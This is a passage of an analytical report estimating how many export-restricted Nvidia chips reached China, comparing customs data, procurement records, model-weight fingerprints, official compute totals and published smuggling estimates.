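One shipment to the Shanghai site shows how customs data can reveal mislabeled goods. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan, the company that disclosed the H200 servers, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document called the goods "storage chassis" but gave a unit price of $264,108, which is far too high for a chassis and normal for an AI server. The product code, 847150, was also for servers. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units.

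A search for Nvidia chips would miss this shipment, but a total for the server code would include it. Economists compare such totals using mirror statistics, which are two countries' separate records of the same trade. Epoch AI published a comparison of this kind for Malaysia in September 2026. Its two totals, each covering 2024 and 2025, were $3.8 billion and $0.6 billion, a difference of $3.2 billion.

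Smuggling could make China's recorded server imports exceed Malaysia's recorded server exports. A smuggler in Malaysia has a reason to hide the goods or their destination, while the importer in China has less to fear from declaring them accurately. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), Malaysian customs officers at an airport free trade zone seized 30 AI servers in October 2026 that the sender had declared as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. If servers like these had reached China and been declared accurately there, they would have appeared in China's server imports but not in Malaysia's server exports.

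Two ordinary causes of mismatches are too small to explain the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't, but adding 10% to Malaysia's export figure raises it only from $0.6 billion to $0.66 billion. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded in different years, but this matters only at the two ends of a two-year period. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay would explain only 5% of the gap.

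Re-exports are a much better innocent explanation. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore, Malaysia records an export to Singapore. If the trader then sells them to China, Chinese customs can still record them as Malaysian, because import statistics generally go by where goods were made. Both records are correct, and the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone smuggled the servers.

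The same rule creates a problem for the smuggling explanation. If Epoch AI's figures follow it, a server made in Taiwan and transshipped through Malaysia should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese. It would add to the Malaysian gap only if the importer declared Malaysia as the origin or if some assembly work in Malaysia justified the label. Smuggled servers could easily meet either condition, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether they did.

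### What the product codes leave out

The two countries may also have put the same goods under different codes. Servers belong under 8471.50, while circuit boards and other computer parts belong under 8473.30. If Malaysia recorded half-built servers as parts and China recorded them as servers, China's figure for servers would be too high relative to Malaysia's, and its figure for parts too low. Comparing the countries' combined totals for both codes would reveal such an honest mistake, but it would also hide smuggling by anyone who deliberately declared servers as parts.

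Neither code identifies the chip. Servers with B200s, with H20s or with no AI chips can all share the code 8471.50. China could legally buy H20s until April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent almost $18 billion on them, more than five times the $3.2 billion gap. If Malaysian factories assembled some of the H20 servers and traders elsewhere sold them to China, those servers could account for a large part of the gap.

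Monthly figures would help to test this. If the gap shrank after April 2025, when official H20 sales stopped, that would point towards H20 servers. Growth in May and June, when the Financial Times found B200s on sale in large numbers, would point towards smuggling.

If the entire gap consisted of smuggled servers, it would represent about 91,000 H100s at $35,000 per chip, or about 76,000 B200s at $42,000. That is between 90,000 and 190,000 H100 equivalents. The true number could be half as large if importers declared gray-market prices, since Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's.

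Smuggling through Malaysia could exceed the $3.2 billion gap. The gap would not include a server that both customs offices recorded as an electric component, or one that reached the mainland inside a shipment declared as Hong Kong goods. It would not normally include smuggling through Indonesia or Japan either.

The Malaysian gap may also contain chips from Megaspeed and the customer in the Supermicro indictment. If all of Megaspeed's missing hardware went from Malaysia to China as declared servers, its $1.7 billion would make up just over half of the $3.2 billion gap. Adding the two figures would then count those chips twice.

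Trade data can also be used one step earlier, by comparing Malaysia's imports with what its data centres can run. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year before and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If all of that had been AI servers at $35,000 per chip, that month's shipments would have contained about 53,000 chips and needed at least 80 megawatts to run. But buyers were stocking up before the May permit deadline, so a shortage of working data centres that spring would not have shown that the servers had left Malaysia.

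### Shipments that name the chip

Some commercial trade databases list individual shipments, with the sender, the receiver and a description of the goods. An analyst can search them for chip names, which avoids most of the problem with product codes. C4ADS (2026) used this approach to find the 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million.

The average of $268,000 per shipment is misleading. One company in Hong Kong accounted for $8.7 million in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The other shipments average roughly $100,000, well under the price of an eight-chip H100 server. Some of those shipments contained the AD102, a chip from Nvidia's high-end graphics cards that is much weaker than an H100.

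All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) reports a similar search, which found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 in total, or about $107,000 per shipment. They went to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. C4ADS looked at the same countries over a period that includes 2024, when at least some of these shipments took place, so its 50 shipments may include them.

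Even a shipment record that names a restricted chip needs interpretation. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so there can be a legitimate reason to send a chip there from Taiwan, though not necessarily to send it on to Hong Kong. The declared values may also be unreliable. Some expensive shipments had suspiciously round values and no entry for weight, freight or insurance.

C4ADS counts only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The $13.4 million is about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap, but the two figures don't contradict each other, because the C4ADS search misses any server labeled as a storage chassis. People moving the most valuable shipments have the most reason to mislabel them. The method is good at showing that particular restricted chips were headed to China or Hong Kong, but very poor at measuring the total.

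### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

In principle, an analyst could apply the residual method to every chip Nvidia sells by estimating the total and subtracting the chips of known owners. Epoch AI estimates the total from revenue, because Nvidia doesn't consistently disclose sales by chip. It estimates known owners' chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and investment figures. The remainder, which Epoch AI calls "Other", would include smuggled chips along with those of thousands of legitimate buyers.

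The errors at this scale are larger than many smuggling schemes. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the revenue Nvidia reports as "Compute", with software and cloud services making up the rest. Nvidia's Compute revenue in 2024 was about $100 billion, so the hardware total varies by about $4 billion across that range, which is more than the Malaysian gap for two years.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, nevertheless published a worldwide figure in November 2026. It estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware. The estimate excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, such as the H20 and H800. It comes from the firm's Accelerator Model, which tracks the production and destinations of AI chips.

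SemiAnalysis doesn't disclose the number of chips, the mix of chip models or how it reached the figure. It may have subtracted the chips held by known owners from total production, or it may have relied on private information about particular shipments. SemiAnalysis also claims that the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, which would be much stronger support if the department published its own estimate.

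Tom's Hardware converts 1.5 gigawatts into chips by counting only the chips' rated power. This gives 1.5 million B200s or 2.14 million H200s, so the "up to" 1.5 million in its headline is the low end of its own range. But data-centre power normally includes the rest of the server. A rack of 72 GB200 chips uses 145 kilowatts in total, or about 2,010 watts per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The table shows how much this changes the chip count.

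| If 1.5 gigawatts means | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s, chip only | 700 | 2.14 million | 2.1 million |
| B200s, chip only | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| H200s with their servers | about 1,500 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| B200s with their servers | 2,080 | 720,000 | 1.8 million |
| GB200s in full racks | about 2,010 | 745,000 | 1.9 million |

If the chips are newer, there are fewer of them but their total computing power is greater. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling and other building loads, all the totals fall. An extra 30% for the building would leave enough power for about 770,000 H200s, or 555,000 B200s worth 1.4 million H100e. So 1.5 gigawatts could correspond to anywhere from under 800,000 to nearly 4 million H100e.

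The whole-server readings are more plausible. The 145-kilowatt figure comes from a SemiAnalysis comparison, so the firm at least sometimes measures hardware by its full power use. The whole-server readings also imply a more believable cost. At $30,000 to $42,000 each, 1.5 million B200s would cost $45 billion to $63 billion, around half of Nvidia's Compute revenue for 2024. With whole-server power, the cost falls to between $22 billion and $30 billion, which is still enormous but more plausible if spread over several years.

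On that reading, SemiAnalysis's estimate may not be far from Epoch AI's, which stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e in total, including 480,000 in 2025. If smuggling had continued at the 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by late November 2026, close to the table's 1.0 million for H200s with their servers. But smuggling may well have slowed in 2026 because of the arrests and the start of US licensing of H200s.

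The two cases SemiAnalysis cites, the Supermicro indictment and the Taiwanese B300 case, cover only a small part of its 1.5-gigawatt total. Even if all 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's Supermicro estimate went to China, they would need only about 143 megawatts, and the Taiwanese servers would add one or two more. Reaching the total would take more than nine other schemes the size of Supermicro's.

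## Finding restricted chips in Chinese data centres and in published models

Researchers have also looked for evidence of restricted chips in use, in Chinese purchasing records, on Chinese networks, and in the AI models that Chinese companies publish. This way, they don't have to trace servers through Malaysia or Taiwan. But to produce a national count, they need to establish that the chips exist, that they are in China, and how many there are, and most finds establish only one or two of these.

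### Public tenders

Chinese universities and state institutes publish records of many of their purchases. C4ADS searched government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts that went through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

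A procurement record names the buyer and often the number of chips, so it's fairly good evidence of location and quantity, but it's weaker evidence of smuggling. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average, while dealers wanted over $110,000 for an H200 in October 2026. Some of the 56 may therefore have been older models such as the A100, which China could import legally until October 2022.

The 56 chips would fill seven servers. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 implies that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in an average half-year, 2,500 times as many. The search misses chips that the documents don't name, but it probably misses many more bought by private companies, since internet companies and AI start-ups don't have to put their purchases out to public tender. Scaling the 56 up to a national total would require knowing what share of restricted chips goes to public institutions,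 and there is no good estimate of that.

### Chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava identified them through Nvidia's own monitoring software, which is sometimes reachable from outside a data centre. This is better evidence that the chips are there than a dealer's advertisement, because the software monitors working hardware.

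Lava couldn't determine where the chips were because a network address identifies the telecom operator that registered it, but not the building that houses the machine. An operator registers large blocks of addresses and can assign them to machines in any of its facilities or to its customers' machines. If the operator also runs networks abroad, the address alone may not prove that the machine is in mainland China.

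The count of 32 chips, or four servers, is a minimum because the search misses every data centre that keeps its monitoring software private, and nobody knows how many do. Nvidia didn't deny the finding, but told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of its chips are in use in approved countries and that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. Half a percent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, and court cases include only detected diversion.

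### The servers in Qingyang

Loan documents can show both where chips are and how many there are. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw financing documents for 32 Supermicro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. The documents describe an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, agreed to rent the servers for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million).

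The owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and had used them as collateral for a bank loan. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records.

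For a national count, it doesn't matter who rented the servers as long as they exist and are in Qingyang. The bank's willingness to lend 200 million yuan against them and the rental contract is some evidence that they do, though banks, like inspectors, can be deceived. But adding the 256 chips to the known diversion cases could count some chips twice. Taiwanese prosecutors say that 74 Supermicro servers with B300s reached China, and the 32 in Qingyang could be among them. The chips on China Telecom's network could also have come from those 74 servers.

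### How a model's weights can identify a chip

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, reported that six recent models from four Chinese companies contain traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The evidence comes from the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that release "open-weight" models publish these numbers for anyone to download.

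Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training starts, software fills the weights with random-looking values generated from a single number called a seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values. The chip splits this work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

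If 48 workers share the job, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the first one puts the same values in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who recovers enough of the starting values can therefore work out both the seed and the number of workers. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

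Training changes most, but not all, of the starting values. For example, weights for symbols that never appear in the training data can keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search. With so many combinations, some will fit by luck. Using a statistical model, he estimated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

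| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows of weights identical |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 rows matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
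| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

The physical tests are the most convincing part. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that of the 24 rows in DeepSeek-V4-Flash that a B300 didn't reproduce exactly, 16 were very close and training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. The H100 did reproduce all 57,344 surviving starting values in the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 couldn't. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

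The layouts could instead have come from AMD's MI300X, which can produce the same ones if only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units are active. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values on which Nvidia and AMD chips give different answers. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't rule it out for the other five, but a lab would have little reason to run AMD chips with about half their processing units inactive. The possibility also matters less because the United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China too.

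Independent checking is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but hasn't named them. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, and the public code lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the four companies.

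DePue's public claims also vary in strength. In a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), he said he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. His report says only that the fingerprint "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". A lab could generate the starting values on one server and train the model on different chips.

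### Rented chips leave the same fingerprint

A B300 in Malaysia produces the same starting values as a B300 in Shanghai. The fingerprints are therefore good evidence that Chinese labs had access to Blackwells, but they don't show where the chips were. This is a serious problem for a count of smuggled chips because Chinese companies rent so many abroad. In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up about a third of the computing power China could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e.

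Moonshot may have used both routes. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, alleged that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi K3's fingerprint is consistent with either source. It doesn't match the B300 servers in Qingyang, because B300s have 148 processing units and the fingerprint indicates 152. Moonshot also allegedly rented those servers only after releasing the model.

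Fingerprints of older chips are even less useful, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same one. Soha reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched the Hopper generation. Those companies could have used legally bought H800s, smuggled H100s, or H200s in a foreign data centre.

The weights don't record the number of chips either. DePue estimates it from each model's size and the amount of training data, assuming the chips that generated the starting values also did the training. He estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. He estimates that the five largest training runs together used about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. There are five runs rather than six, probably because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training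 K3 further.

At the B200's conversion rate, 12,000 Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100e. That is less than 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips and less than 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented ones. Either smuggling or renting could easily have supplied all 12,000, so DePue's findings barely change the plausible range for smuggling.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the government enforces the rule strictly and grants few licences, smuggling will be a likelier explanation for Blackwell fingerprints in future large Chinese models. But the rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States. The fingerprinting method also doesn't work on every model. DePue found no fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and he can't examine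 models whose weights are private.

### Estimating the total from what China's AI needs

Researchers can also estimate how many chips China would need to do all its AI work, instead of looking for individual chips. In April 2026, Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that training Chinese models and serving them to users would take roughly 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as ChinaTalk's supply-side total. The two authors compared notes only after finishing their estimates.

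For training, the basic calculation is:

**Chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training)**

DePue's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash assumes that the chips achieved 35% of their rated speed. If they achieved only 25%, DeepSeek would have needed 40% more of them. The top of his wider range is 18 times the bottom, even though the model's weights are public. A national estimate also has to cover failed experiments, unpublished models, and the computing power needed to answer users' questions. Companies disclose much less about these.

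The agreement between ChinaTalk's two totals is mildly reassuring about the overall scale, but it is very weak evidence about smuggling, because a demand-side estimate includes every chip in use, wherever it came from. Subtracting ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, domestic production and rented chips from Corvino's 2.8 million leaves about 410,000 H100e that could be smuggled. If his total were 15% too high, nothing would be left, and ChinaTalk is confident in that total only to within an order of magnitude.

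### China's official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own national total. At a press conference in January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said that China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second.

Converting this total into chips requires knowing the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. China Daily doesn't give the format. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, another government agency. The speech gives the same total for the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflops. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a page on an obscure website, gives the agency's July 2026 figure as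 2.45 million petaflops in 16-bit format. The 2025 figure is therefore probably 16-bit too, but this isn't confirmed.

An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits, so the ministry's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS would equal about 1.6 million H100s. If the figure meant 8-bit operations, it would equal only about 800,000, far below the 1.36 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for legal imports and domestic production alone. This is another reason to favour the 16-bit reading, unless the ministry leaves out a large part of the country's chips.

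The official figure of 1.6 million is compatible with anything from no smuggling to almost all of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 1.36 million leaves 240,000, but this remainder is too uncertain to count as smuggled chips. Legal imports and domestic production total 955,000 H100e at the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges and 1.67 million at the high ends, so the remainder could be anywhere from about 650,000 to zero.

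It's unclear which data centres the ministry includes in its official total, and whether owners report smuggled chips. Chinese law gives owners little reason to hide the chips, but they may worry about US sanctions. The growth of the total is also hard to interpret.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100s, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
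| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |

The June 2025 figure comes from Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), and the March 2026 figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 810,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If half of the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count and half of Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 went into service in those six months, they would account for about 690,000 H100e. More smuggling could explain the rest, but so could faster domestic production or a decision by the ministry to count more data centres.

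A breakdown by manufacturer would be far more useful than the total. An analyst could subtract China's legal imports of Nvidia chips from the official Nvidia figure, and most of the remainder would be smuggled. The Chinese government may already have much of the necessary data, since by July 2026 it had connected 1.45 million of the 2.45 million petaflops to a national monitoring platform.

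## Combining the estimates and adding them to China's total

Beijing has not provided a breakdown by manufacturer, so anyone who wants a national total has to choose a modelled figure for smuggled chips. The main estimates are from Grunewald and Fist (writing for CNAS), ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. Their figures look fairly close, but they cover different years, convert chips to H100e differently and share much of their evidence.

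### The estimates by year

Epoch AI compared the three when it published its own estimate in April 2026. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
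| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates of the number of smuggled chips are close. Epoch AI's median is 24% higher than CNAS's for 2024 and 30% higher than ChinaTalk's for 2025, and both differences are small compared with the intervals. In H100e, the gap grows to 54% in both years because Epoch AI thinks the smuggled chips were more powerful.

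For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with the two thirds it attributes to the CNAS estimate. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's medians work out to 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies about 30% Blackwells if a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e and every other chip as one. Applying Epoch AI's mix to ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips would raise ChinaTalk's 2025 figure from 312,000 to about 370,000 H100e, so the mix explains roughly a third of the gap between the two 2025 estimates and the number of chips explains the rest.

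The richer mix is better supported from the spring of 2025 onwards, since the evidence on Supermicro, Megaspeed and the sellers reported by the Financial Times in each case includes large numbers of Blackwells. But small dealers may well have stocked older chips.

None of the estimates covers 2026, and the two that run to the end of 2025 show the total growing fast. Epoch AI spreads its 2024 figure over the year in line with H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33%, or about 52,000 H100e, in the last. The average for 2025 was 120,000 H100e a quarter. Combining a smuggling estimate for December with a national total for June could therefore introduce an error of more than 200,000 H100e.

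ChinaTalk's cumulative interval for the two years is too wide because its limits are exactly the sums of the yearly low ends (17,500 and 176,000) and high ends (780,000 and 565,000). If the yearly errors are independent, the interval should be roughly 250,000 to 1.1 million.

The median would also change, rising to about 490,000. Each year's distribution has a long tail of high values, so an unusually high draw in one year raises the total more than an unusually low one reduces it. This makes the median of the sum higher than the sum of the medians. Using this median, the gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates shrinks from about 210,000 to 170,000 H100e.

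### How much evidence the estimates share

The similarity between the three teams' estimates is much less reassuring than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS median and Epoch AI's resale model reuses most of the CNAS inputs. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both used the Financial Times' billion-dollar figure and the Supermicro allegations to set their 2025 figures. The researchers also read each other's work, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for feedback.

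If the CNAS range for sales per seller is twice as high as it should be, correcting it would lower ChinaTalk's 2024 figure from 140,000 to 70,000 and Epoch AI's resale estimate from 700,000 to about 350,000. All three estimates would have been too high for the same reason, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

Epoch AI's diversion model is the main exception, because its most uncertain input, the detection rate, doesn't appear in the CNAS calculation. If the resale half dropped to 350,000 and the diversion half didn't change, the combined median would fall only to about 500,000. The strongest agreement in the field is therefore between the two halves of Epoch AI's estimate.

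Even those halves overlap, because the brokers "William" and "Mike" and the smuggler Leslie Zhou are on both of Epoch AI's case lists. Epoch AI also says that some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale could have come through the scheme in the Supermicro indictment. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro repeatedly, including as a source for the large reseller Gate of the Era, but it also named Dell and Asus products and gave no proportions. A mistake about those servers could skew both models in the same direction, although the overlap doesn't count any chip twice, because Epoch AI averages the models instead of adding them.

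### How Epoch AI gets to 660,000

Epoch AI combines its diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million) with its resale estimate of 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). It draws a random total from each model, takes a weighted average of the two, and repeats this many times. It gives the diversion draw more weight because court documents support more of the quantities in the diversion model.

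The result is a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the blend gives 60% of the weight to the diversion estimate, whose median is 530,000. A weighted average of the two medians would be only about 600,000.

The long upper tails cause the difference. If a draw from one model is 200,000 and a draw from the other is 2 million, their simple average is 1.1 million, which is 5.5 times the low draw but just over half the high one. Over many draws, this raises the median. Approximating both models as lognormal and using the same 60/40 weights gives a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, so weights near 60/40 probably explain the published figures.

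Averaging also narrows the interval. The blend is extremely low only when both draws are low, which seldom happens when the draws are independent. The combined estimate therefore has a lower limit of 290,000, although neither model's own lower limit is above 230,000.

### Other ways to combine the models

An analyst could instead combine the same two models as a mixture, which picks one at random for each draw and keeps its number unchanged. This suits someone who thinks one model may be badly wrong but doesn't know which. If each model is equally likely to be picked, and using lognormal approximations, the median is about 605,000 and the interval runs from roughly 195,000 to 1.9 million.

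Precision weighting treats the two models as measurements of the same quantity. It combines them on the logarithmic scale, where the standard deviations are about 0.66 for diversion and 0.70 for resale. Each model's weight is proportional to the inverse of its squared standard deviation, which gives diversion 53% and resale 47%. The combined median is again about 605,000, but the standard deviation falls to 0.48 and the interval narrows to between 270,000 and 1.3 million.

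| Rule | Median H100e | 90% interval | What it assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging draws (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Independent, so they partly cancel |
| Mixture | 605,000 | 195,000–1.9 million | Either model could be wrong, and nothing cancels |
| Precision weighting | 605,000 | 270,000–1.3 million | Independent, with neither model leaning high or low |
| Precision weighting, half-correlated errors | 605,000 | 230,000–1.6 million | Partly shared |

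The medians barely differ, so the choice of rule mostly affects the width of the interval. In the last row, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors (on the logarithmic scale) widens the precision-weighted interval almost to that of a single model. Correlated errors also widen the interval from Epoch AI's rule. If the errors were fully correlated, averaging the draws would give an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

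Some correlation between the estimates seems unavoidable, because they share cases and the conversion to H100e. But most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate and the sales of an average dealer, which are separate unknowns. The correlation probably makes the published interval somewhat too narrow, more so at the bottom than at the top. The mixture is better for anyone who has to plan for the possibility that a whole model is wrong.

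### ChinaTalk's total, line by line

The table breaks down the total that ChinaTalk published in April 2026.

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| **Chips inside China** | **1.82 million** | | **64%** |
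| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| **Total** | **2.84 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

AMD accounts for about 22,000 H100e of the legal imports, mostly through the MI308X, and Nvidia for the rest. Domestic production includes roughly 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its newer 910C, which together come to about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head is second with 70,500. ChinaTalk's shipment figures for some smaller makers stop around June 2025, so the domestic estimate is slightly less current than the smuggled one, which covers the whole year.

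Adding the four low ends and the four high ends gives an interval of 1.75 million to 4.8 million for the total, which has the same problem as the interval for smuggling. Treating the lines as independent gives roughly 2.3 million to 3.9 million, and allowing for shared errors would widen that a bit.

ChinaTalk's matching demand-side estimate starts from a minimum of about 558,000 H100e and scales it up by assuming that the whole fleet runs at 20% of capacity.

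### What share of China's compute is smuggled?

An analyst can replace ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips with Epoch AI's figures and keep ChinaTalk's other figures. The total then depends on whether the analyst counts rented chips.

| Smuggled chips | Share of chips inside China | Share with remote access included |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 18% | 11% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 25% | 16% |
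| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high) | 54% | 40% |

Epoch AI's statement that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, and possibly a majority, therefore applies to the chips inside the country. When remote access is included, smuggled chips make up less than half of the total even at the high end. An article that gives the share as "a third" and another that gives it as "a sixth" may be using much the same evidence, with a different median and a different denominator.

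The smuggled share changes more slowly than the number of smuggled chips, because those chips are also part of the total. Epoch AI's high figure is five and a half times its low one, but the smuggled share of chips inside China only triples. The other parts of the total affect the share less. With smuggled chips at the median of 660,000 and legal imports unchanged, moving domestic production from the bottom of ChinaTalk's range to the top lowers the smuggled share from 39% to 30%.

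Chinese-made chips could still need a bigger discount than the range allows if they fall short of their specifications. Smuggled Nvidia chips have a different handicap because, as ChinaTalk points out, Nvidia won't service large clusters of them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to include it in the table.

### How much compute does China rent?

Remote access is the largest line in ChinaTalk's April total, and ChinaTalk calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". The estimate starts with data centres abroad that Chinese companies have built or taken over, above all a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor. It then adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for rentals in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals. Its weak point, like that of the diversion model for smuggling, is a guess about what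 is missing from the public record.

At the median, rented chips add 56% to the computing power inside China. In May, King (2026) similarly argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than 60%.

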